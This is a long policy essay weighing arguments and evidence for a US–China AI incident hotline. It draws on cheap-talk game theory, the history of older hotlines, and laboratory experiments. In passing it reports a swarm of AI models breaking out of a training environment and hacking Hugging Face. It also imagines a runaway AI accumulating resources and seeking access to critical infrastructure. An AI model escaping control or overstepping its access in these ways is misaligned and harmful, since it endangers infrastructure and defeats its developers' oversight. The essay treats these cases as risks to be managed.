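# Would an AI crisis hotline between states work? The skeptical arguments and the evidence

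## What an AI hotline would do and what skeptics say against it

A crisis hotline is a direct text, voice or video link that two governments set up in advance for emergencies. The best-known example is the Moscow–Washington hotline, a text link between the American and Soviet (now Russian) leaderships, in service since 1963. The two governments built it because ordinary diplomacy had proved too slow in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the time, the Soviet embassy in Washington still gave its messages to a telegraph company's runner, as Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. Other rivals copied the idea. In 1998, the United States and China announced a secure phone link between their presidents, according to War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects their defense officials, followed in 2008.

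An AI hotline would do the same job for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm through malfunction, loss of control, theft or misuse. The idea has moved from think tanks to governments in about two years. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed one modeled on the Moscow–Washington line (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called in a speech for AI crisis hotlines with China (Pearl, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*, 2026).

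Proponents imagine states using the hotline when an autonomous weapon malfunctions close to the other side's forces, or when an AI-driven cyberattack hits banks or power stations and nobody can yet tell who started it. They also have in mind thieves copying and sharing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with the right hardware can run). Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, said they covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats.

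Such events share the danger that one state will misjudge another's intent. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of the company's training environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the swarm had hacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen an attack coming from an American company's systems. Quickly telling Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack might have helped Washington a good deal, provided that Beijing believed it.

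### Lines, talks and duties to notify

A hotline differs from a dialogue, which is a series of meetings with an agenda where officials explain their policies, compare definitions and review past incidents. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, makes the same distinction for US–China military relations, saying that hotlines allow timely contact just before and during a crisis, while recurring defense talks clarify intentions and reduce miscalculation. The September 2026 agreement also lists an AI dialogue and an incident channel separately, as the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. A hotline can still depend on a dialogue, because officials need somewhere to write the rules for the line. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* gives that task to a standing dialogue.

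A third arrangement is incident notification, in which one government tells another, by an agreed procedure, that an incident has happened or is under way. The notice could travel over a hotline or by some slower route. Whether a government must send it is a separate question. Inside a country, the law can oblige companies to report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority, in slides for a workshop published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made such reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). No authority can impose such a duty on two states, so it exists between them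 only if they agree to it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear accidents in 1971.

### Two proposals

Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organization Founders Pledge, published his proposal in June 2024, just after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. He wants a line that covers civilian and military AI. It could be a new channel, or the two governments could agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines.

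He gives two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that nobody intended what the system is doing. In the other, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced AI, which has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and seek access to systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act. The first call is an explanation that China has to decide whether to believe, while the second is a request for joint action against a threat to both countries.

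Ruhl would add an agreement modeled on the US–Soviet one of 1971, which also provided for warnings of planned missile launches. Similarly, each government would tell the other about major AI training runs or new AI-enabled military systems. This goes well beyond an emergency line, since the governments would have to share information even when nothing had gone wrong. He argues that the politics are manageable because experts in both countries have backed similar measures, including a US national commission on AI and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military.

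He acknowledges that the evidence is limited, because most crisis communications are classified and nobody can rerun history without the hotline to see what difference it made. He also grants that both governments would have to use the line, and that China has ignored such tools in past crises. He sees this as a reason to work harder on a shared habit of using them.

The other proposal is narrower and more worked out. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published provisional recommendations after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Both work at IAPS, a think tank on AI policy. They find four gaps in the existing US–China lines:

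- **Speed.** The Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI incident may not wait that long.
- **Expertise.** The officials on existing lines lack the specialized knowledge to judge how serious an AI incident is and to avoid misreading it.
- **Protocols.** The two governments have no common definitions or procedures for AI incidents.
- **Resilience.** Contact tends to break down when relations sour, and Beijing has left American calls unanswered.

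Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually degrades. The threshold is high, but because the event only has to endanger life or property, a state could give a warning before anyone is harmed. Other classifications separate danger from actual harm. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, uses "incident" for harm that has occurred and "hazard" for harm that is only plausible. If two governments used "incident" to mean different things, they could disagree about whether a call was due.

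Elmgren and Koh would place the channel in civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political shocks than the military. On the American side they suggest the State Department, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the leading AI developers. On the Chinese side they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the lead AI regulator. A notice could then reach people who understand it without first going through senior political officials. Officials would exchange routine messages to keep the line working. Everything would be voluntary, so Elmgren and Koh use the word "notification" instead of "reporting", which sounds regulatory.

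They also restrict the line to technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Arguments over blame, and clearly hostile acts that one government attributes to the other, would go elsewhere. This is a sensible way to keep the channel out of politics, but it is hard to apply to a cyberattack of unclear origin. In the first hours, the victim doesn't know whether the attack is a shared problem or a hostile act, and so doesn't know whether to use the line.

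### What skeptics predict

Doubts about official AI talks with China are common even among people who favor them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls the skepticism appropriate and notes that former US officials share it. For an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel asked seven former officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from AI safety work and unofficial expert talks, to rate twelve topics for a dialogue on AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and drawn mostly from Kimmel's contacts, but the result fits the general impression that people who have taken part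 in negotiations with Beijing expect less from them.

Skeptics argue that the line would be either symbolic, meaning that a crisis would run the same course without it, or counterproductive, meaning that it would make things worse.

The claim that a hotline has no effect and the claim that it does net harm need different evidence. A single well-documented crisis in which a message changed what the other side did would refute the claim of no effect. A long run of unanswered or useless calls would support it, though a line may also sit idle because nothing bad enough has happened. Showing net harm takes more than one bad episode. It requires some reason to think that the government would have acted better without the line, and a comparison with whatever good the line did at other times. Elmgren and Koh argue that the channel is among the cheapest instruments available, which is a decent answer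 to the claim that it is useless but does not address the claim that it is dangerous.

**The receiver will not believe the message.** A government that had launched an attack would also call it an accident, so the listener learns little from the words alone. Game theorists make the same argument about cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and can't be checked by the receiver. Senator Richard Blumenthal made a related point about AI talks as a whole when he told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies that a notification system needs no prior trust, only an acceptance that both sides are vulnerable, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That may be true of setting the system up, but Beijing would still have to decide whether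 to believe a particular message. If the skeptics are right, receivers will discount unverified words and act on what they can see.

**Nobody will answer.** Kimmel warns that calls on an AI hotline could go unanswered, as on the Defense Telephone Link, where the Chinese military declined an American call in 2023. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the two governments could easily set up a hotline but questions whether they would use it effectively. Both of the proposals above acknowledge this history, so the dispute is about whether a new line would do any better.

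A related worry is that whoever answers the hotline will be unable to act. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the September channel as, for now, little more than an open line between Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body behind it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize a follow-up, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process".

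**The line will carry false reassurance.** A government whose model has escaped might say that it has the problem under control, perhaps only to save face, and the other government might then leave its networks open for another day. This objection comes mainly from the study of deception in older crises and has rarely come up in the debate over AI hotlines. It also conflicts with the claim that governments won't believe what they hear on the line, since a message can't reassure a government that doesn't believe it. A skeptic who makes both objections has to argue that governments tend to believe the wrong messages, which is a stronger prediction and easier to test.

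**The line will leak intelligence.** To report an incident usefully, a government has to describe which model was involved, how it got out, what it broke into, and how the defenders noticed. Blumenthal thought a US–China channel on AI would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Elmgren and Koh exclude intelligence exchange from their hotline, but competitors often want these kinds of technical facts. A case in which a rival exploited information it learned through such a line would support the claim.

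**The line will encourage risk-taking.** Economists call this moral hazard, when people take more risk because something has made the consequences of an accident less severe. Chinese commentary on the US military often includes a similar complaint. In China-US Focus, a commentary site, the argument is that Washington stresses managing crises after they start because it wants excuses for provocation, while Beijing would rather the United States did not provoke in the first place. With an AI hotline, the worry would be that a government allows a riskier test or deployment because it counts on a phone call to smooth over any accident. Few people, if any, seem to have made this argument about AI hotlines. If it is right, governments would take more risks after a line opens, which is hard but not impossible to observe.

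**The line will displace harder agreements.** Leaders announce a hotline, take credit for it and feel less pressure to do anything difficult. Kimmel reports the hawks' argument that both governments may want talks to fill out a summit statement, look responsible or stall binding instruments, though he still favors cooperation on shared risks. Yang considers the September summit a missed chance to build a real early-warning system. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to explore a more ambitious step, an understanding on the pace of frontier development.

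R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* raises the opposite concern, that productive talks could drift into binding constraints that hurt whichever side honors them. Negotiating history can test both claims, because hard agreements should become less common after an easy one if displacement occurs and more common if drift does. Displacement is also the only harm a hotline could cause if it were never used.

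Much of this case comes from military hotlines, and not all of it applies to AI. Yang points out that nuclear arsenals, unlike most AI risk, belong to a handful of states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command. A defense ministry usually knows what its own forces have done. A ministry calling about an AI incident may have heard of it from a company an hour earlier, and Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, so even an honest caller could be wrong. But a runaway model or a gang with stolen weights may threaten both governments, which gives them less reason to lie. The military record is probably a better guide to whether officials would answer a call than to what they would say about a shared danger.

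Proponents such as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026) respond that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. On this view, even a hotline that nobody uses in a crisis gives officials contacts and working habits they can use elsewhere.

The evidence on these claims comes from formal models of when rivals believe each other, experiments and wargames, the record of older hotlines, known cases of deception and leaks, the history of arms control, and AI talks and incidents since 2024.

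## Theory: when a rival's message can be believed

The objection that nobody would believe a hotline message is an old one in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out when a listener can learn from a speaker who might want to deceive them, often with firms and job applicants in mind, and political scientists have applied the same reasoning to rival states. The results suggest that messages can be believed more often than the phrase "cheap talk" implies, but they give little reason to believe one kind of message that a hotline would carry.

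### How conflicting interests destroy information

Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can still have consequences because the listener acts on what he hears. If he acts on a falsehood, he will do something he regrets, which may also hurt the speaker. When it would, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

Farrell and Rabin give the example of a firm that is hiring a woman called Sally for either a demanding job or an easy one. Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job if her ability is high and would be miserable in it if it isn't. She then wants the firm to know her ability, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, so she wants that job whatever her ability. The firm then learns nothing when she says her ability is high, even if she is being honest. Farrell and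 Rabin call a statement self-signaling when the speaker wants it to be believed if it is true and not if it is false.

Many conversations fall between these cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows some quantity and may want the listener to misjudge it slightly. They showed that the speaker will reveal only which of several ranges the quantity falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected the proof, but the theorem still holds.

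Suppose that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory in state A, and that A knows how bad the damage will be on a scale from 0 to 100. State B wants its response to match the true figure, while A wants a response 10 points milder to limit the embarrassment. If A reported a precise number, B would add 10 to it, A would foresee this and subtract another 10, and so on, until B could learn nothing from the number.

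If every figure is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the mismatch, A can credibly report only two broad categories. A says "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. B responds to each with the average for that range, which is 35 or 85. If the true figure is 80, A wants a response of 70, and because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is, A admits that the incident is serious. If A wanted a response only 5 points below the true figure, three categories would be possible. If the gap were 25 points or more, A couldn't credibly say anything.

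If this carries over to real incident notices, a notice that used two or three grades of severity would be easier to believe than one that gave a detailed score, because a state that wanted to lie would have to misstate the severity by a lot.

A listener can also decide to ignore everything the speaker says. The speaker then may as well talk nonsense, so the listener is right to ignore him. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of this kind has one. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. People normally start from the literal meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two governments that define "incident" differently lack part of that shared language. Common definitions and protocols like those Elmgren and Koh recommend would let the governments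 understand each other's messages, but wouldn't make those messages more believable.

States on the edge of a conflict have stronger reasons to lie than Sally does. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states ever fight, given that war is costly and some bargain would usually leave both better off. His explanation is that each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength or resolve. Ignorance of these alone would not explain war, because the states could ask each other.

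In Fearon's model, one state decides how much territory to seize, and the other, whose costs of fighting are secret, then gives way or goes to war. Before the seizure, the threatened state can announce anything it likes. If the announcement costs nothing, the aggressor seizes the same amount whatever it hears (unless it chooses at random), and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. This is because if some announcement led to a smaller seizure, every threatened state would make it, including those that had no intention of fighting, so the aggressor would learn nothing from it.

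On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Honest warnings like this one are discounted because a state that was bluffing would have said the same thing.

Most of the states Fearon discusses exaggerate their willingness to fight, whereas a government calling about an AI incident would be playing down its hostility. Fearon describes that incentive too, giving the example of the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, who in 1914 pretended to go along with a British proposal for mediation so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor.

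### Accident or attack: a worked example

An AI agent from state A disrupts B's power grid. B thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and has to decide whether to hold back or retaliate. Suppose that these are B's payoffs, on an arbitrary scale where 0 is the best result:

| | It was an accident | It was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **B retaliates** | −6 | −2 |

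B averages −5 if it holds back and −4 if it retaliates, so it retaliates. If *p* is the chance of an accident, holding back is worth −10(1 − *p*) and retaliating is worth −6*p* − 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 4/7, or about 57%, and above that B holds back. B is already fairly close to this point, at 50%.

Then A calls and says that it was an accident. An innocent A would certainly say so. Let *q* be the share of attackers who would say the same. By Bayes' rule, B should now put the chance of an accident at 1/(1 + *q*). If every attacker lies, the chance is one half, the same as B's estimate before the call, so the message makes no difference. If at most three attackers in four lie, the chance is at least 4/7 and B holds back.

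So B may be right to act on the message even if most attackers lie, but it gains less as more of them do. If B holds back when it hears "accident" and retaliates otherwise, it averages −1 − 4*q*, where *q* is the share of attackers who lie. Its average is −1 if all attackers are honest, −3 if half lie and −4 if three-quarters lie, which is no better than having no line.

But the skeptics are right under the example's assumptions so far, because an attacker has no reason to be honest. If B holds back whenever it hears "accident", every attacker will say "accident", just as every Sally claims high ability when the demanding job pays more.

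The numbers also help with the tension between the skeptics' two claims, that a rival's messages will be disbelieved and that they will give false reassurance. If half of attackers lie, a third of the "accident" messages that B hears are false, but B is still right to act on them. A call will sometimes fool B, yet on average B does better with the line than without it. The line does B net harm here only if B overestimates A's honesty. If B thinks that half of attackers lie when all of them do, it holds back every time and averages −5. A few examples of successful deception are therefore weak evidence that a hotline is dangerous, unless they also show that the victim was too trusting in general.

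B's opinion of A before the message also matters. If B first thinks an attack is three times as likely as an accident, it should ignore the message unless at least three-quarters of attackers are honest. If B first puts the chance of an accident at 60%, it can hold back even if all attackers lie.

### What would make lying risky

B can't check the message when it arrives, but it may learn the truth later. Suppose the attacker gains 4 if B believes the lie and loses 10 if B catches it afterwards, perhaps through delayed retaliation or sanctions. If the chance of getting caught is *c*, the lie is worth 4 − 10*c* on average, so lying is worse than honesty once *c* exceeds 40%. If B catches the lie before acting on it, the attacker never gains the 4, and the threshold falls to about 29%.

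The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If the penalty were 5 instead of 10, B would have to catch late-discovered lies 80% of the time. If it were less than 4, even certain exposure would not deter an attacker.

Evidence that falls somewhat short of the threshold helps B less than one might expect. If the chance of detection is 30% and a liar incurs the penalty whether or not B believed him, the two sides can settle into a pattern where three in four attackers lie and B holds back after three in four "accident" messages. Innocent callers do much better than they would without the line, because B usually spares them, but B's average payoff is still −4.

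Economists model evidence as well as talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. In the simplest of these games, the listener can infer guilt from silence, because anyone with proof of innocence would produce it. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) models a speaker who has both cheap talk and a second channel where misreporting is costly. A phone call followed by technical records would roughly fit this model.

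The obvious records of an AI incident are logs of the instructions the agent received, the tools it used and the machines it reached. If somebody in A's government ordered the attack, the logs might contain the order. But A holds the logs and could edit or invent them. Developers could make later tampering detectable by regularly depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs with an outsider, though this would show only that nobody changed the logs afterwards, not that they were complete. An attacker also may not need to give an incriminating order. It could release an agent with vague instructions and weak safeguards and wait for it to find B's grid, and the logs would then look much like those of an accident.

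Investigators could question the engineers and rerun the model. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) suggested something similar for nuclear accidents. Each side would have observers on standby, and when the host country wanted to prove its good faith, it could invite them to see the evidence it chose and report home. He thought this worthwhile and not very expensive, but acknowledged that observers could do harm if they helped an enemy find targets.

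The AI version has the same drawback, because files that clear A of an attack may also show how its best models work and where its security is weak. An innocent A might therefore refuse access and look guilty. Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning, while the Russians were confident that they would win. Japan might have obtained concessions by proving its strength, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

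A government may even benefit from leaving its rival in doubt. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom model a small country that refuses weapons inspections and find that uncertainty about its arsenal partly substitutes for having one, though it doesn't always prevent an attack. In their model, cheap talk can trigger an inspection. A call on an AI hotline could likewise prompt a check that might verify what the call alone can't prove. A neutral body would make the check easier to accept because a mediator can collect information from both sides and release only part of it, as Farrell and Rabin point out.

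Time is probably the hardest problem, because forensic work on a serious intrusion can take weeks and B may have only hours. Logs and inspections would then work mainly by deterring lies, so the two governments have to agree on access before a crisis.

### Reputation and costly signals

A state that expects to use the line again has something to lose by lying on it. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) treats diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that repeats indefinitely. A state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating for a while and is less likely to get what it wants, so a reputation for honesty is worth protecting. In the power-grid example, the penalty of 10 could represent five later incidents in which A is innocent but loses 2 each time because B no longer believes it.

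Reputation can make a message credible only if lies come out reasonably often and leaders care about later incidents. A line reserved for rare emergencies meets these conditions poorly, since a leader who expects one grave crisis in a decade, and expects to be out of office before the next, has little reason to protect their credibility. Fearon also allows for reputation, provided that the states meet often enough in sufficiently similar situations. AI incidents may be common enough, but A's honesty about small malfunctions might give B little idea of what A would say after an attack.

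The other well-known remedy is a costly signal, an act or message that a deceiver would find too expensive to imitate. Fearon gives the usual ways in which states show that they are willing to fight:

- building weapons
- mobilizing troops
- signing alliances
- supporting troops abroad
- making public commitments that would hurt leaders at home if they backed down

He warns that such signals can raise the risk of war, since some of them convince precisely because they are dangerous.

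A government calling about an accident has to signal the opposite. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Without that difference, an attacker would make any gesture that an innocent state would. After the blackout, A could shut down the data center where the agent ran, or tell B about the software flaw that the agent used. Disclosing the flaw would deprive an attacker of a weapon, while an innocent A would lose much less. In the example, an attacker has to lose more from the gesture than the 4 it would gain from the lie, and an innocent A has to lose less from it than from B's retaliation.

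A must also dare to send the signal. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe a long dispute over whether well-meaning states can always find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to convince a rival but is still safe enough to send.

Words can also be believable when they are risky to say. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a threatened state can fight or back down, but it also has other options, such as seeking new allies, building arms or striking first. A hostile statement may provoke these reactions, so a rival that makes one anyway has revealed something about its intentions. The same reasoning would make an admission of guilt believable, but it doesn't help a caller who wants to calm the other side down, because reassurance doesn't carry that risk.

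### Agreeing on what happens next

Schelling, whose work on bargaining shaped much of the early thinking about hotlines, was more concerned with how the two sides would respond to an accident than with proving what had caused it. "Accidents do not cause war", he wrote. "Decisions cause war." He thought it might help to tell the other side that an accident had happened, ask it to sit still, and say that you also regarded it as an accident. Even if the two sides couldn't establish exactly what had happened, they might be able to verify that neither was preparing for war because of it.

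He also saw that two rivals who had gone on alert would have trouble standing down, because each would be afraid to relax first. A means of quick negotiation would let them do it in step. The Stanley Center (2020) quotes Schelling's view that rivals also find it hard to agree on limits to a conflict that has already started, partly because it is so hard to negotiate at all.

Rivals who can't talk have to look for a stopping point that is obvious to both, such as a border. Farrell and Rabin show why talking is better with an example of two people who want to eat together. The obvious meeting place is the restaurant at the railroad station, which is also the worst in town. If one of them says "I'm off to Eatery 2", they both eat well. She wants to be believed only if the message is true, and once she is believed, she has every reason to go there. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing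 when being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through. Similarly, a call could let two states trading cyberattacks stop that afternoon, when otherwise they might continue until one side's power grid was down.

This works if both states care much more about stopping than about where they stop. When they disagree about where, Farrell and Rabin expect the dispute to cancel out much of the gain. A promise to stop may also be less reliable than a promise to turn up for dinner.

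Farrell and Rabin discuss this problem with a story in which Artemis and Calliope must each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Both get 9 if they hunt the stag together, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she does better when Calliope hunts the stag, so she will promise to join her either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope therefore learns nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal, which experiments can test.

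*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) contains the strongest theoretical result in favor of talk. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither did, but would arm if they expected the other to. A very small share will arm no matter what. The most nervous of the rest arm for fear of that small share, which gives slightly less nervous governments a reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions, this continues until an arms race is certain.

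Baliga and Sjöström then let each government send a free message, either conciliatory or aggressive. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, which gives all of them a reason to send the conciliatory message, and if they all did, nobody would learn anything. The fairly tough governments send the aggressive message because they want above all to do the same as their rival. This makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty. The peaceful governments send the conciliatory message, and so do the few that will arm regardless. Because the fairly tough governments reveal themselves, the messages carry information, and the probability of an arms race can fall from one to almost zero.

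The result depends on truly aggressive governments being very rare. Baliga and Sjöström also say that it doesn't apply to war if striking first brings a large advantage, and that cheap talk can't solve the problem of an unreliable warning system. The result concerns uncertainty about a rival's preferences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in a chapter on conflict and imperfect information, list this alongside uncertainty about a rival's past actions, which is B's main problem after the blackout. So the model gives little reason to believe A's account of the blackout, but a better reason to think that talk could stop the mutual alarm that follows.

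Schelling himself emphasized the ability to wait. He argued that accidents are dangerous mainly when each side thinks it must strike quickly or lose its chance, and that forces able to survive a first strike remove much of this pressure. Backup systems for the power grid would have the same effect. If they cut B's loss from 10 to 5 when it holds back after an attack, B would hold back whenever the chance of an accident was at least one in three. It would therefore hold back at even odds without any message from A.

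Talking can't solve the other cause of war in Fearon's paper, which is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain they both prefer. If striking first improves a state's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful bargain will hold, even between states that understand each other perfectly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to a race for superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops it. If that is right, a leading state's assurance over a hotline that it won't exploit its advantage would be worth little, because the state could mean it today and still have good reason to break it next year.

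### Which messages the skeptical argument covers

The cheap-talk argument is weakest when both governments face the same danger. If a model is copying itself onto servers in A and B, A wants B to find the copies and has little to gain from misleading it. The same is true if a criminal group uses stolen weights against both countries. Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system in a third country's laboratory also involves a shared danger. B should still consider whether A might send a false warning to trick it into disconnecting important systems, but B can check its own servers before it does anything drastic.

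A's and B's interests clash when B is harmed and A is a plausible culprit. This can happen even when a third party carried out the attack. A government would say "criminals stole our model" whether it was innocent or had hired the criminals. The claim is much easier to believe if A was harmed too.

A single incident can easily involve both kinds of interest. A government with a runaway model on its hands may be honest about the escape, because it needs help, and still understate the damage, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. For that reason it makes more sense to sort the messages than the incidents:

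| What A says | Would a deceiver want B to believe it? | Does the skeptical argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent is on your servers too, and this is how to find it." | Rarely, and B can check | Hardly |
| "Let's both stop our countermeasures at noon." | Only if A could gain by breaking the pause | In part |
| "Criminals stole the model and attacked you." | Yes, if they were working for A | Yes, unless A is also a victim |
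| "We have it under control." | Yes, to save face or gain time | Yes |
| "It was an accident." | Yes | Yes, without evidence or a costly signal |

The skeptical argument therefore applies to reassurances that A gives about its own conduct without evidence. That is a serious limitation for a hotline, because Washington would have wanted to tell Beijing "nobody ordered this" if OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese bank, and it would say the same about a malfunctioning drone swarm in the South China Sea. Elmgren and Koh's plan to keep blame and hostile acts off the line would leave the more believable messages but exclude some of the calls that governments would most want to make.

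But the two kinds of message can support each other. If A says that the blackout was an accident and also gives B working instructions for stopping the agent, B has more to go on than A's word, because an attacker who gave such instructions would be undoing its own attack.

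## Experiments and wargames on communication between rivals

In the laboratory, people who can make promises to each other cooperate much more than people who can't, even though by Aumann's argument Calliope should learn nothing from Artemis's promise to join the stag hunt.

Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does badly if all of them do. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 comparisons between players who could talk and players who couldn't. Talking raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis covered 35 years of experiments and also found that communication significantly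 increased cooperation.

Balliet found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, but written messages raised it by only 0.46. An effect of 0.46 means that the average player who could write to the others cooperated more than about 68% of those who couldn't. A text link like the Moscow–Washington hotline uses the weaker medium. Talking also helped small groups less than large ones, and two governments are the smallest possible group. Still, even the smaller effect is evidence against the claim that unenforceable words change nothing.

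The kinds of messages players could send also mattered. Cooper and Kühn (2009) ran a game in which players could collude, as firms do when they fix prices. When players could choose only from a limited set of messages, collusion rose at first and then quickly collapsed. When they could chat freely before playing, it fell at first and later recovered. Explicit threats to punish cheating were by far the most important messages for collusion. This is a slight problem for Elmgren and Koh's plan to keep a hotline to technical facts, because two governments that have agreed to stop their countermeasures may need to discuss what happens if one of them doesn't. The finding has little bearing on a first notice of an accident, which doesn't require a promise.

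Players also seem to interpret a rival's messages properly only when they believe they share a goal with it. In *Only the illusion of possible collusion?*, an experiment with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, only players with that belief correctly used the messages to predict the rival's next move. The experimenters suspected that the conditions for cheap talk to work are rare. If governments behave like these players, a hotline message about a runaway model will do more good when both sides have already agreed that runaway models threaten them both.

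### When the players want different things

Laboratory results are less encouraging when one player gains from misleading the other. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reviews several such experiments. In a bargaining game where one side had private information, people behaved much the same whether or not they could talk. In another, liars got better deals at first, but their partners punished them later. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals In Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale, 2004), 80 people, in groups of 20, decided whether to enter a market with limited room. When signals were free, players exaggerated their intention to enter, but according to Tingley and Walter this did not influence how the others played. These results are roughly what the cheap-talk model predicts.

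Tingley and Walter's own experiment had a different result. A defender faced eight challengers in turn, who each decided whether to enter the defender's market. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight. The rest were weak and earned more by giving in, though a weak defender might fight early on to scare off later challengers. Challengers could see how the defender had responded to earlier entrants but not whether it was strong.

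After five repetitions without messages, defenders could privately tell each challenger whether they would fight. Nobody else saw the message, and the two never met again within that repetition, so a defender had nothing to lose by bluffing. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat. Defenders did threaten in 91% of cases, but the threats deterred many challengers. In the first round, 83% of challengers entered when there were no messages, but only 38% entered after a threat.

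The threats contained some information. Weak defenders fought more often in the first round when they could threaten first, although the evidence for this is weaker. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed that the defender understood the game, or that some people dislike lying or going back on what they have said.

The effect had disappeared by the third round, and in late rounds a threat made entry slightly more likely. By then challengers could see what the defender had done, and they learned more from that than from what it said.

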